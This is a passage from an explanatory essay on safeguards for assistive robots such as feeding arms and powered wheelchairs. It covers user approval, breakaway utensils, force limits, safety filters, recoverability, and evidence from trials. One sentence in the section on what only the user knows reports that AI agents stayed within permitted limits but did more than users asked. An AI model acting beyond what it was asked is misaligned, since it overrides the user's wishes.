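A caregiver could approve the bite instead of the user, or both could approve it. Hospitals have long used a similar arrangement, in which two nurses check a medicine before a patient receives it. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the drug and dose without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, such as "this is 5 milligrams of morphine, isn't it?"

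In 2016, observers at a children's hospital in Sydney watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of those doses, but nurses did one for only 36, or 1%. Another 92.5% received a primed check, and the rest received an incomplete check or none. Counting errors of every severity, there were 72 per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without. After adjusting for differences between nurses, patients and conditions, the observers found no significant association between double-checking and errors.

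When the check was optional, doses that nurses chose to double-check had fewer errors (29 per 100, against 37 for the rest). Perhaps a check works better when someone has a reason for it, though nurses who choose to check may also be more careful in other ways. There were too few independent checks to show whether they work.

A randomised simulation with 82 nurses, published in March 2026, tested independent checks. Nurses working alone caught 66.3% of planted errors, and pairs caught 77.7%. Two nurses who each caught 66.3% would together have caught 88.6% if their misses were independent, so the second nurse added only about half the gain expected in that case. Experienced nurses improved from 63.2% to 82.5%, while those with less than five years' experience did not improve significantly. The study also found evidence that the less experienced nurses checked less carefully when they knew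 someone else would check after them. With pairs, each set of medicines took about five minutes longer.

An earlier review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors or harm compared with single-checking. Only three of its studies reported whether and how they had distinguished independent from primed checks. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed why nurses skip or weaken the procedure. The reasons include interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse, and a belief that the risk is low.

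*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* describes primed checks on children's wards that developed to satisfy a two-signature rule. One nurse said of a familiar dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". A caregiver who has approved the same lunch all week could easily think the same way.

A caregiver who reads the label on the sauce before looking at the arm's screen makes an independent check, which could catch an allergen that both the software and the user have missed. The check is primed if the caregiver first sees "chicken with gravy" on the screen. Reading the label once before the meal would also take less time than approving every bite.

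However, the caregiver doesn't know whether the user wants the next mouthful, and each may assume the other is watching. Requiring a caregiver to approve every bite would also bring back some of the dependence the arm is meant to reduce. If the user can communicate, it makes sense for the caregiver to check the food and for the user to decide when to eat it.

### What only the user knows

Anthropic's testers had to recognise commands that were dangerous no matter who had asked for them, but many of the feeding arm's errors depend on what the user wants. A piece of potato, for example, is a mistake only if the user doesn't want it. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* had seen agents stay within the permitted limits but do more than the participants had asked, so permission rules do not fully capture what a user wants. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people changed their minds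 about what counted as a correct result while the agent was working, and warn that people may not think to mention some of their preferences.

The testers' 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often she would refuse an unwanted bite. She knows her own wishes, the fork is coming towards her own face, and she tastes any mistake within seconds. She has less of an advantage when she can't easily see the danger, such as peanuts in a sauce or a camera estimate that places her mouth 5 cm too high. Fatigue and habit could affect how well she catches these hazards as much as they affected the testers. None of these experiments measured how often users of an assistive device catch either kind of error.

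Each confirmation may also take her more effort than a mouse click takes a programmer. She may have to hold her gaze still, move her head to a switch, or produce a brain signal that a decoder sometimes misreads. Suppose 5 of every 100 proposed bites are unwanted, and a decoder reads her "yes" or "no" correctly 90% of the time. Even if she answers perfectly, the confirmation step stops, on average, 4.5 unwanted bites and 9.5 wanted ones. She then has to repeat herself to get the wanted ones, which tires her further. A separate switch that she can press reliably would be a much better way to confirm.

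Approval is also a form of consent. Putting a fork in someone's mouth without her agreement is an intrusion, even if it carries the right food with very little force. A person who can't push the arm away has few ways to refuse other than withholding approval. An automatic check is worth adding if it catches more errors than she does, but it doesn't justify moving the fork without her agreement. She may prefer to agree once to several bites, as the auto-continue setting allows, provided she can withdraw her agreement while chewing.

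## Which errors can physical limits stop?

After the user approves a bite, the device still needs a safeguard to keep the fork from hurting her. This can be anything from a weak piece of plastic to a program that corrects every motor command. Safeguards with less software have fewer ways to fail but are cruder, so many devices combine several.

### Parts that break or bend

Chang, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *Design of a Breakaway Utensil Attachment for Enhanced Safety in Robot-Assisted Feeding*, built a spoon holder that snaps when the robot hits someone too hard. They 3D-printed it in a U shape, with a slot that concentrates the stress in one place. They aimed for a breaking force of 65 newtons (N), the most that the ISO 15066 standard allows a collaborative robot to exert on a face. To make sure the holder would also survive normal use, they measured the forces involved in scooping uncooked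 black beans and multiplied them by 2.5 for safety, which gave a minimum breaking force of 25 N.

They then dropped weighted holders onto a force sensor from increasing heights. Three holders of the chosen design survived a drop from 4.2 cm, at about 63 N. At 4.4 cm, two broke and one survived a force of 65.0 N. At 4.6 cm, all three broke. The holder therefore breaks at or slightly above the limit, and the 65 N figure comes from one surviving part. A version with a deeper slot broke at about 45 N, which would leave more room for variation between prints and still exceed the 25 N minimum. The tests covered only straight-on impacts and did not use a robot arm.

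A weak motor also limits force without software. If a joint has at most 5 newton-metres of torque to spare after holding up the arm, it can't push with more than 10 N half a metre from the joint. This limit holds for a slow push but not for a collision, because a moving arm already has momentum. Weak motors are also a poor fit for feeding, where the arm has to push hard into food but only gently near the face. A motor too weak to hurt the user's lip could not skewer a carrot.

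A third option is a mount that bends. In *Balancing Efficiency and Comfort in Robot-Assisted Bite Transfer* (2021), the fork was not rigidly attached to the arm, so it could give way in the mouth.

The shape of the utensil matters as much as the force. A force of 1 N on the tip of a fork tine, perhaps one square millimetre in area, produces more pressure than 65 N spread over a square centimetre. Gordon, Jenamani and colleagues (2024), in *An Adaptable, Safe, and Portable Robot-Assisted Feeding System*, describe soft silicone utensils for feeding inside the mouth, mounted on a holder with a deliberate weak point. If the holder breaks, only the silicone tip stays in the mouth. The holder had never needed to break while feeding anyone, so its record shows that it can survive meals but not that it would break in time.

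### Stops and force thresholds

A hard-wired stop cuts the power to the motors directly, so it works even if every program has crashed. The robot in *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* had a physical button of this kind. Its on-screen stop button sent a command from the browser through a server, and any part of that path could fail.

An emergency button may work through software rather than being hard-wired. The Washington arm uses a standard accessibility button that plugs into the laptop's audio socket. Pressing it makes the watchdog program shut down the robot's controllers. If the watchdog freezes, the arm takes half a second to halt, and a fork moving at 10 cm a second would travel another 5 cm in that time. For users who couldn't move their heads to reach the button, Gordon and colleagues had an experimenter sit beside the robot with a switch that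 cut its power, a backup that someone eating alone at home would not have.

Force thresholds depend on a sensor, software and a well-chosen limit. In *In-Mouth Robotic Bite Transfer with Visual and Haptic Sensing*, the software aborted the movement if the force on the fork exceeded 3 N. Such a threshold is hard to set because normal eating also produces force. *Balancing Efficiency and Comfort in Robot-Assisted Bite Transfer* reports that a bite often jolts the fork harder than the contacts that make feeding uncomfortable. A threshold low enough to prevent all discomfort would therefore often stop the arm when the user bit down.

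The people who choose the threshold may also rely on another safeguard. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* describes a program that detected anomalies from cameras, sound, touch and force. For a study with eight people with motor impairments, the researchers made it less sensitive to avoid false alarms. That was reasonable because an experimenter was always ready to press a stop button, but the same setting might be unsafe in a home.

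### Why one arm might need both 3 N and 65 N limits

The holder's breaking point and the software stop can't replace each other. A holder that broke at 3 N would snap while scooping beans, and a software stop set at 65 N would allow more than twenty times as much force as the stop used in the in-mouth study.

Breakaway parts and software stops also work on different timescales. In one of Chang and colleagues' calibration drops, the weight, moving at 0.86 m/s, stopped within about 3 mm, which takes roughly 7 milliseconds. The controller in the in-mouth study ran 1,000 times a second, so it would get about seven readings in that time, and the arm would still have to slow down. A breakaway part doesn't have to calculate anything before it releases. For a slow push, the software stop is better because it can act while the force is still mild.

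The software stop relies on an accurate force sensor, a program that runs on time, a threshold that suits the current phase of the meal, and motors that respond to commands. The breakaway holder relies on each print being as strong as the ones tested, the blow coming from the front, and this particular user being able to tolerate 65 N. Because the holder needs no sensor or computer, it avoids the most obvious causes of both limits failing together. But if the force sensor wrongly reads zero, the arm could press on her lip with 40 N indefinitely without breaking the holder. Both limits therefore protect against a hard collision, but only the software stop protects against a moderate push.

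### Arms that give way

Compliant control makes an arm yield when something pushes on it, as a caregiver's hand would. The in-mouth study did this by correcting the force that the arm was about to apply:

$$f_{\text{corrected}} = f_{\text{planned}} - k_P\,f_m - k_I\int f_m\,dt$$

Here *f*<sub>m</sub> is the force measured at the fork. The first correction responds to the current push. The second adds up the push over time, so a gentle but steady push also moves the fork away. The constants *k*<sub>P</sub> and *k*<sub>I</sub> set how readily the arm yields.

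The researchers used high values (7 and 20 per second) while the fork entered the mouth, so that the user could guide it. As the fork left, they lowered the values to 2 and 1 in the exit direction, because otherwise the user's teeth could hold the fork and stop the arm from pulling it out. An arm that yielded strongly throughout failed to deliver 7 of 66 bites, mostly because the person didn't manage to take the food. The two-phase version failed 4 times and a stiffer one 3 times. The differences are small, but they show that more yielding isn't automatically better. Participants generally rated the two-phase version safer and more comfortable than the other two.

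Compliance also helps the arm adjust to head movements that the camera misses. The system located the mouth once and then required the user to keep still for a ten-second movement, so the arm depended on its force sensor to adjust if the head moved later. If the sensor had a constant error of 0.1 N, the second correction would grow by 2 N every second unless the program capped or reset it, and the arm would drift with nobody touching it.

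### Replacing a dangerous command

A safety filter checks each command before it reaches the motors. If the command would break a constraint, the filter replaces it with the closest command that would not. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* gives a common form of constraint, called a barrier condition:

$$\dot h(s,a) + \kappa(h(s)) \ge 0$$

The function *h* measures how far the current state *s* is from danger. It is positive when the device is safe and zero at the edge of the safe region. The term with the dot is how fast *h* changes under command *a*, and κ increases with *h* and is zero when *h* is zero. Under this condition, the device must approach the edge more slowly as it gets closer, and at the edge it may not move any closer.

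Suppose a powered wheelchair must stay 0.2 m from a wall. Let *h* be the distance to the wall minus 0.2 m, and let κ(*h*) equal *h* per second. The chair may approach the wall at up to 1 m/s when it is 1.2 m away and 0.5 m/s when it is 0.7 m away, and it must stop at 0.2 m. If the user uses the joystick to request 1.2 m/s at a distance of 1.2 m, the filter reduces her speed to 1 m/s. If she drives at an angle, the filter can slow her motion towards the wall without slowing her motion along it, so the chair keeps moving alongside it. If the chair is already closer than 0.2 m, *h* is negative and only commands that move it away satisfy the condition.

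A simple speed limit can leave a robot stuck. *RoboAssist* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid robot that fetched supplies in simulated surgery. Its walking speed falls as it nears a protected zone around the surgeon and reaches zero at the boundary. The limit applies in every direction, so if the zone moved and reached the robot, this rule alone would prevent the robot from walking away.

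The barrier condition keeps a device safe only if *h* describes the real danger, the device responds to commands as the model predicts, and the measured state is correct. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that these conditions often fail in unstructured places, which would include most homes.

### A correct formula with an old map

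Stopping distance shows how this can happen. For a device moving at speed *v* that can brake at rate *a*, the distance it needs is

$$d_{\text{stop}} = v\,t_{\text{delay}} + \frac{v^2}{2a} + d_{\text{margin}}$$

The first term is how far it travels before the brakes respond, and the second is how far it travels while braking. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* works through an example for a warehouse robot, with numbers that would also suit a powered wheelchair at walking pace. At 1.2 m/s, with a delay of 0.25 s, braking at 1.6 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 m, the result is

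$$0.30 + 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.95\text{ m}$$

If the chair has less than 0.95 m of clear space ahead, it should already be slowing down.

Suppose a visitor has left a suitcase 0.8 m in front of the chair, but the software is using a minute-old map showing 3 m of clear floor. The formula compares 3 m with 0.95 m and lets the chair continue at full speed into the suitcase. The physics and arithmetic are correct, but the distance is wrong. A safety filter using the same map would also let the chair continue, because its *h* would be far above zero.

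The formula also assumes that the obstacle stays still. The chair takes one second to stop, and a person walking towards it at 1.4 m/s covers 1.4 m in that time, so the chair needs 2.35 m of clear space. Every half second of unnoticed delay in the map adds another 0.7 m. If a wet ramp halves the assumed braking rate, the original 0.95 m becomes 1.4 m.

One remedy is to subtract the possible error from the measured distance and to assume a larger error as the map ages. More generally, the software can allow a command only if it is safe in every situation that fits the available evidence. An old map fits many situations, so the chair would slow down until its sensors had checked the floor. A bumper switch works without a map, but at 1.2 m/s the chair would travel at least 45 cm further after contact, so a bumper is useful mainly at low speed.

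### Harm without excess force

All these safeguards work with force, speed, position or distance, and many harmful actions look normal by those measures. Kim and colleagues give the example of a robot handing someone a knife, where a physical filter can't detect that the context makes the handover dangerous. A care robot could gently hand over the wrong tablet. A feeding arm could bring dry toast to someone who can't swallow it safely, and the fork would register the same forces as with suitable food. An arm that wipes the user's mouth when she doesn't want it to might press with only half a newton, well within the limit for her face.

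Designers can use physical limits to prevent some of these hazards. They can keep the arm out of a zone around the eyes, or require it to hold a knife with the blade pointing away. This works only for hazards that someone has listed in advance and that the software can recognise. It doesn't work for the toast unless another layer can identify the food and has information about what the user can swallow.

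Speed limits give some protection even against errors the physical-control layer can't detect, because they give the user time to react. If the fork covers the last 20 cm at 5 cm a second, she has four seconds to notice that it is carrying the wrong food and press the switch, compared with one second at 20 cm a second.

### When stopping is dangerous

Most of these safeguards stop the machine when something goes wrong. This is sensible when a feeding robot's fork is above the plate, but some tasks have moments when stopping is one of the worst options.

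A powered wheelchair takes about six seconds to cross a 7-metre road at 1.2 m/s. If it mistakes a shadow for an obstacle halfway across and brakes, it leaves its user stopped in traffic. Slowing down and giving the user full control of the joystick would be safer, if she can steer without help.

A hoist that stops while lifting someone out of bed leaves the person hanging in a sling. Cutting the power could let the person fall, unless the hoist has a brake that holds the load without electricity. Even then, someone needs a way to lower the person by hand. A feeding arm without brakes could also sag towards the user when a hard-wired stop cuts its power.

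A fork that freezes inside the mouth is also a hazard. If the arm is stiff and the user coughs or has a muscle spasm, the movement can push her palate against the tines. The robot in *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* stops after an anomaly and then moves its arm back to the starting position. This is usually safer than leaving the fork in place, but it could hurt her if the fork has caught on something. A breakaway utensil frees her from the arm but leaves the detached piece in her mouth, and a user who can't lift her hands has to spit it out or wait for help.

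How a robot restarts also matters. Jia and colleagues' robot has an emergency stop that stays on until someone outside the system releases it, which prevents a faulty robot from restarting by itself. However, the stop also overrides the movement that would take the robot's hand away from a person, so the hand could stay where it was when the fault occurred. In an operating theatre a colleague can help, but someone at home alone might have to wait for hours.

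These cases change how a designer should set detection thresholds. Gordon and colleagues prefer that their software raise a false alarm than miss a real muscle spasm. That preference is right if a false alarm delays the user by a few seconds. On a road crossing, a false stop can be as harmful as a missed detection, so making the detector more sensitive may not make the wheelchair safer.

### Letting recovery decide how much autonomy to allow

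In *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, Liu and Liu (2026) argue that a machine must be competent at an action before it may perform it, and that how much authority it gets should also depend on whether people could recover from its plausible failures. They use four criteria: whether the failure can be detected, whether the action can be interrupted, whether its effects can be reversed or treated, and whether the harm has a limit. In their example, if a machine that repositions a patient doesn't meet these criteria, the hospital should restrict the action, redesign it or refuse to authorise it.

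The table applies these criteria to some assistive tasks.

| Action | Detect the failure? | Interrupt safely? | Reverse or treat the effects? | Limit the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skewering the wrong food | Yes, the user can see it | Yes | Yes, the arm can put it back | Yes |
| Putting a fork in the mouth | Yes, by force sensor or by feel | Only if the arm can yield or withdraw | Usually | Yes, with a blunt tip and low force |
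| Lifting a person out of bed | Partly, if sensors monitor the sling and load | Only if the hoist holds the load without power | Yes, by lowering the person, unless they have fallen | Only if it prevents a fall |
| Crossing a road | Only if the sensors work | No, not in a traffic lane | Not after a collision | No |
| Handing over a tablet | Not by any force sensor | Yes, until the person swallows it | Sometimes, with medical care | Depends on the medicine |

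The Washington arm's force limit is about fifty times higher for skewering than near the face, yet skewering is the easiest action here to recover from. This is another reason to ask for the user's approval before the gentler movement towards her mouth rather than before skewering. The table also suggests changes to the other tasks. A brake and a manual lowering handle would make the hoist much easier to interrupt safely, and checking the tablet's label before the handover would let someone catch a wrong medicine while there is still time to act.

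Liu and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents*, distinguish reversing an action from recovering the situation. Their paper is about software that manages patients' care over time, but the distinction also applies to robot-assisted feeding. Nobody can reverse a swallow, but if the food blocks the user's airway, the situation may still be recoverable when a caregiver is in the room. It is much less recoverable when the user is alone. It could therefore be reasonable to give the same arm, serving the same food, more autonomy when a caregiver is present.

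They also divide the remaining chance of recovery into three parts: the patient's physical condition, whether people are available to help in time, and how reliable the information is. A strength in one should not make up for a critical weakness in another. For example, an attentive caregiver can't compensate for a record that wrongly lists toast as safe.

An assistive system's authority should narrow while there is still time to correct a problem. The wheelchair, for example, should check its sensors, its battery and the user's wishes at the kerb, where stopping is harmless, rather than halfway across the road.

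Liu and Liu present both proposals as frameworks that still need empirical testing. A strict reading would forbid a wheelchair from ever helping its user across a road. But her own driving fails the same criteria, since she can't safely stop in traffic or undo a collision either. For such actions, a regulator would also need to compare the assisted crossing with how she would cross without assistance.

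## What do trials of assistive devices show about their failures?

Trials of feeding robots record in detail what goes wrong in use, but they rarely show which safety layer dealt with it. The most useful counts come from the six meals that people with motor impairments ate on campus with the Washington arm. Nanavati and colleagues recorded how many problems each person solved through the app and how often a researcher had to step in.

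| Participant | Bites eaten | Failed attempts to pick up food | Problems the user solved | Researcher interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 15 | 4 of 19 | 8 | 1 |
| P2 | 24 | 13 of 37 | 2 | 10 |
| P3 | 31 | 14 of 45 | 7 | 7 |
| P4 | 30 | 4 of 34 | 22 | 3 |
| P5 | 23 | 6 of 29 | 5 | 1 |
| Jonathan Ko | 14 | 4 of 18 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 137 | 45 of 182 | 47 | 24 |

Users solved 47 of the 71 problems in the last two columns, or about two-thirds. Nearly half of those 47 belong to P4, whose device kept covering the app with full-screen pop-ups. The other five people solved 25 of 46. (The counts evidently leave out many of the failed pick-ups, since P2 had 13 of those and solved only 2 problems.)

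Nobody finished a meal without help from a researcher, who stepped in about once every 12 minutes on average. Fifteen interventions were physical, such as moving the plate or straightening the fork in the gripper, and nine involved the software, such as restarting a program. In these examples the arm failed to act but injured no one, and without a researcher the user might have been left with a stationary arm and half a meal. Participants might have solved some of the problems by steering the arm themselves, but the researchers had not shown them how.

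Ko did have that option during his ten meals at home, and he needed it. The arm delivered at least 80% of bites by itself in six of the meals and picked up at least 80% by itself in five. One reason he had to help was a shared-sensor fault of the kind described earlier. Transport had damaged a screw hole in the camera's housing, which tilted the camera slightly. An error of 0.05 radians, about 3 degrees, could put the fork 5 mm off centre and make food roll away. The camera also locates the user's face, but the reported effect was on picking up food.

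Light reflecting off Ko's forehead also caused false face detections, so he had a caregiver put a cap on his head. With auto-continue switched on, a false detection could have started the arm moving towards him. Ko caught this fault in the automatic part of the authorisation layer by watching the detector's output before the meal. He could do this without a researcher, but it took attention, and he found that he couldn't work while eating, as he had hoped to.

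### Few failures, and few tests of the safeguards

An older trial reported much better results. In *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator*, eight people with motor impairments used a large two-armed robot in a laboratory to eat yogurt and fruit, and 99 of 100 attempts succeeded. The one failure was a false stop, when a participant accidentally pressed the on-screen stop button.

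This is good evidence that the robot could deliver those foods in that room. It shows little about the safety layers, because they are only tested when a dangerous error occurs, and the paper doesn't report how many occurred in the 100 attempts. If none did, the result would have been the same with the force sensor turned off. The anomaly detector's contribution is especially hard to judge because its sensitivity was reduced.

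The first author, who has no impairment, had earlier eaten with the robot on 22 days. In that test, 16 of 444 attempts failed (3.6%). The causes were a camera fault, false alarms from the anomaly detector, collisions involving the utensil, a system freeze and unknown problems. The paper gives no count for each cause, so readers can't tell how many failures were collisions that the layers missed and how many were false alarms that one of the layers created. Reducing missed collisions and reducing false alarms require opposite changes to the detector's threshold.

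Henry Evans, who has quadriplegia and can't speak, used the same type of robot at home for three days. He made more than 130 feeding attempts in morning, evening and night-time light. The paper describes 70 as free of anomalies, but the rest shouldn't be counted as failures because the sessions also tested the anomaly detector. Because Evans has difficulty chewing and swallowing, the researchers sat him upright and served only yogurt to reduce the risk of food entering his airway. Those precautions protected him from a hazard that the robot's force limits could not have detected, so a safety claim based on his meals would have to include them.

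Developers can also test a detector on recordings. Park, Kim and colleagues (2016) did this in *Towards Assistive Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* with an early version of the robot, after five able-bodied people had used it to eat yogurt. Their new detector did better than earlier ones on the recordings. Such a test can show whether the software would have raised an alarm, but not whether the arm would then have stopped in time or how the person would have reacted.

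Two newer systems have been tested in homes, in very small trials. *FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) describes a feeding robot that users can adapt to their needs, and reports a test with two care recipients for three meals each. *WAFFLE* later tested the same robot with two people at home, who each ate 12 bites, using wearable sensors to time the arm's movements.

In the second trial, a participant sneezed and the arm paused because the wearable sensors had detected the change. This is a rare direct observation of an intent layer catching a late bite. The same sensitivity to head and throat movements caused the false stops described earlier, when people opened their mouths early, so both effects should be assessed together.

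In an earlier stage of the research, 15 able-bodied participants compared three ways of timing a bite, by using the wearable sensors, an open mouth or a fixed 45-second interval. Participants rated the timing as appropriate in 28 of 30 cases with the sensors, 26 with the open mouth and 21 with the interval. The comparison changes part of the intent layer and leaves most of the robot the same, as a test of that layer should. But the ratings measure whether the timing felt right, and nobody counted how many unwanted bites each method let through.

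Their ratings also can't replace a measure of accuracy. On recorded data, the sensor software's stop and go decisions matched the reference decisions only 67% of the time with a fixed threshold. That average doesn't separate mismatches that don't matter, such as a bite arriving a second earlier or later, which a person may not mind, from those that could matter a great deal, such as the arm advancing while the user is coughing.

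### A caregiving robot with and without its constraints

Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Embodiment Meets Environment*, come closer to removing a safety layer. Their software builds a 3D model of the room, the robot and the people. Some safety constraints are fixed in advance, such as a minimum distance from people. A language model adds others to suit the task and the user's preferences, such as not blocking her view of the television. A safety filter then adjusts the robot's movements. It must obey the fixed constraints but may relax the others.

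The researchers tested this in 130 simulated homes, on feeding, meal preparation, bathing and grooming tasks. They measured the share of time steps in which the robot satisfied every constraint. The table shows their results for one robot arm, averaged over eight scenarios.

| Version | Average | Worst scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Full system with perfect perception | 92% | 74% |
| Full system | 84% | 66% |
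| Full system without the shared model of room, robot and people | 60% | 45% |
| A different method with fixed safety constraints only | 51% | 42% |
| No constraints | 37% | 31% |

The constraints clearly changed the robot's behaviour, but the rise from 37% to 84% doesn't mean that injuries fell, because the measure counts blocking the television and pointing a knife at someone as equal violations. Even with perfect perception, the robot broke at least one constraint 26% of the time when bathing someone in bed. It is unclear from the averages whether those lapses were dangerous.

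Wu and colleagues also report how often the robot completed its task without a collision, which is closer to what a user would care about. The full system did so about 95% of the time, while the version without constraints often did so less than 45% of the time in complicated scenarios. But this measure doesn't separate collisions from failures to finish, because a robot that stops halfway also counts as unsuccessful. One of the rival methods often stopped because it had generated spurious constraints that made the task impossible.

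Removing "the constraints" also removes parts of two layers. The minimum distance belongs to physical control, while a rule against pointing a knife at a visitor depends on the situation and is closer to authorisation. The method with only fixed constraints scored 14 percentage points above the version with none, and the full system scored another 34 points above that. These differences are only a rough guide to each layer's contribution, because the fixed-constraint method is a different program, not the full system with one part switched off.

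The researchers then tested real robots with five people aged 20 to 26 in each scenario. In social dining, participants rated the full system significantly higher than the unconstrained one for perceived safety, appropriate behaviour and satisfaction. Perceived safety may differ from actual safety. The force threshold that triggers an emergency stop was apparently active in both versions, so the unconstrained robot still had some protection.

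In the cooking scenario, where the robot held a knife, the researchers rightly left out the unconstrained version for safety reasons. As a result, the study did not compare the constrained and unconstrained versions with human participants for the tool with which the constraints matter most. Any trial that removes safeguards around people will face the same limit, so it has to make errors harmless first.

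### Wheelchairs and devices already on sale

The CoNav wheelchair trial measured a physical failure, collisions, and found that shared control reduced them. This is stronger evidence of a safety benefit than a rating, and it suggests that the driver and the software each corrected some of the other's mistakes. But the chair's three layers share one calculation, so changing the driving mode changed all three, and the trial can't show which layer caused the reduction.

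Someone with a tremor would send a noisier joystick signal, which could make the assistance more useful or make the software misread her more often. A trial with able-bodied drivers can't show which effect is larger.

Adverse-event reports are another source of evidence for devices already on sale. Manufacturers and users file them when a device may have caused an injury or has malfunctioned in a way that could cause one. The US Food and Drug Administration publishes such reports in a database called MAUDE. The reports cover devices such as powered exoskeletons, motorised frames that help people with weak or paralysed legs to stand and walk.

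These reports can reveal a hazard that no trial was large enough to find. They can't provide a failure rate, because nobody knows how often people used the device without incident or what share of the incidents they reported. If *N* is the number of reports, *r* the share of incidents that lead to a report, and *U* the number of uses, then

$$\text{incidents per use} = \frac{N}{r\,U}$$

Suppose a database contains 12 reports of falls with one exoskeleton. If the exoskeleton's owners have used the device 60,000 times and reported every fall, there has been one fall per 5,000 uses. If they have used it 12,000 times and reported one fall in ten, there has been one fall per 100 uses. The 12 reports fit both cases, though the second rate is 50 times higher.

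Changes in the number of reports are just as ambiguous. A rise could mean that the device has become less reliable, that more people own one, or that a news story has prompted owners to report old incidents. Several reports may also describe the same event, and some may give the wrong cause. A broken ankle, for instance, could result from a software error, a badly fitted frame or fragile bone.

The larger problem for judging layers is that the errors they catch usually go unreported. If an exoskeleton's software misreads a shift in weight as a request to step, and a balance check then blocks the step, the user may notice only a short delay. The database would contain the errors that the balance check missed but almost none that it caught, so calculating the check's miss rate would require the device's own logs.

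### Does the researcher count as a layer?

Anyone who can stop the machine during a trial helps protect the participant. During the campus meals, one researcher ate with the participant, another took notes, and a third monitored the software and could shut it down. Two or three researchers were present at Ko's home. In the trials of the older robot, an experimenter always had a button that cut the power to the motors.

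A caregiver could replace some of this help. An occupational therapist judged that the Washington arm had moved Ko from "dependent" to "supervision" at meals, which means a caregiver stays on standby. But a caregiver who is doing the laundry won't respond as quickly as someone watching the arm, and usually won't know how to restart its software. Ko also thought his caregivers might reasonably prefer to feed him themselves if the robot took too long to set up.

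People also use the device differently when researchers are present. Ko said that without them he would have taken a bite, worked for half an hour and then taken another. While he worked, the arm would have waited near him for much longer than it did in the trial. Nanavati and colleagues conclude that researchers should eventually be absent from long-term studies.

Restaurants would be an even harder test. Kashyap and colleagues describe them as unsupervised places where conditions keep changing, and argue that developers have largely not explored them. The campus cafeteria was closer to those conditions, but only one of the six meals took place there.

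When disabled people use a whole feeding system, researchers generally test only one version of it. When researchers compare versions with and without a safeguard, they generally do so with people without impairments or in simulation. Part of the reason, Nanavati says in the University of Washington's account of the project, is that researchers have to control everything else about the meal to test one component in isolation. That control makes the comparison cleaner but excludes the forehead reflections, pop-ups and damaged screw holes that caused trouble outside the laboratory.

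### An experiment that would separate the layers

In the missing experiment, researchers would switch each layer's protection on and off in every combination, which for three layers gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of the device. The arm still needs a request, so some form of intent layer must remain, but the researchers could remove its checks, such as the step in which the user picks an outline of the food. Removing the authorisation layer would let the arm start every requested movement, and removing the physical-control layer would lift its force and speed limits.

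Feeding-robot researchers have already used a design of this type for another purpose. In *Kiri-Spoon*, Keely, Franco and colleagues (2025) tested a soft utensil that closes around food. Sixteen people without disabilities used it or ordinary cutlery, with different levels of help from the robot's software. Because the researchers varied the utensil and the software separately, they could show that the new utensil and better software worked better together than either did alone. They measured success in getting food to the mouth, but the same design could be used to measure protection.

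Dangerous errors are too rare to wait for, so the researchers would deliberately introduce harmless ones. The hazards in the table are adapted from the five for the composite feeding arm.

| Hazard | Harmless version | Where to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong food | The software swaps the chosen item for another that the user also likes | With users |
| Allergen | A safe sauce counts as forbidden for that meal | With users |
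| Late bite | A private signal tells the user to act as if she no longer wants the bite she has just approved | With users |
| Misplaced face | The software shifts the estimated position of the mouth by 5 cm | Simulation, then a mannequin |
| Excess force | The software requests a push above the limit | Simulation, then a mannequin with force sensors in its face |

Simulation comes first because it can run all eight versions thousands of times, including those that no ethics board would allow to be tested on people. It would also show which versions never finish a meal. Tests on the mannequin would then cover what simulations often get wrong, such as a delayed stop or a fork that bends. With real users, the physical limits would stay on, which leaves four versions, with the intent and authorisation checks each on or off.

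Throughout the trial, every software check should log what it would have decided, even when it is switched off, so that researchers can see from a single bite which checks would have missed the same error. Logs aren't enough to test the user's own checking, because a user who knows that software is checking for allergens may look less carefully at the sauce. Researchers can detect this change only by actually switching the software on and off and telling her when they do.

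For each hazard, the researchers would compare the share of planted errors that get through. Let *m* be that share, with a subscript for the checks in use. The overlap between two checks is

$$R = \frac{m_{\text{both}}\;m_{\text{neither}}}{m_{\text{intent}}\;m_{\text{authorisation}}}$$

Suppose all wrong bites get through when there are no checks, 20% get through with only the intent check, and 30% get through with only the authorisation check. If the checks were independent, 6% would get through both. If the trial finds that 15% do, *R*, the ratio of the observed rate to the expected one, is 2.5. Either both checks tend to miss the same errors or the user pays less attention when she has both. Comparing her decisions at the switch on the same kinds of error, with and without the intent check, would help to distinguish these explanations.

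Most bites should contain no planted error. Otherwise, participants would become suspicious, as they may have in the approval study, where half of the requests were unsafe. The bites without planted errors would also be used to measure the false-stop rate. Participants should know in advance that some bites will be wrong, but not which ones. The trial should include people who use different inputs and have different impairments.

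Suppose researchers plant one error in every 20 bites and test each of the four versions against each of the three user-tested hazards 20 times. The trial would need 240 planted errors and 4,800 bites. At the campus average of about 23 bites a meal, this is roughly 210 meals, or seven each for 30 people. That would be a large study for this field, but 20 errors per combination of version and hazard would give only rough estimates. If 3 of the 20 got through, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%.

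The trial would need to treat the researcher at the stop button like the other layers, logging the time and reason for every press and every adjustment of the plate. If the researcher stops the arm before any other layer has responded, the analysis should count that bite as one the device failed to handle alone, even though nobody was hurt. Once the physical limits have passed their tests on the mannequin, the researcher could watch from the next room, and later only collect the logs. Any rise in unfinished meals or uncorrected errors would then show how much of the earlier success depended on someone standing beside the arm.

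## Can another layer make a device less safe or less useful?

An extra layer can do harm simply by blocking actions that the user wanted. If each of three layers wrongly blocks 5% of good bites, and their false stops are independent, the share of good bites blocked is

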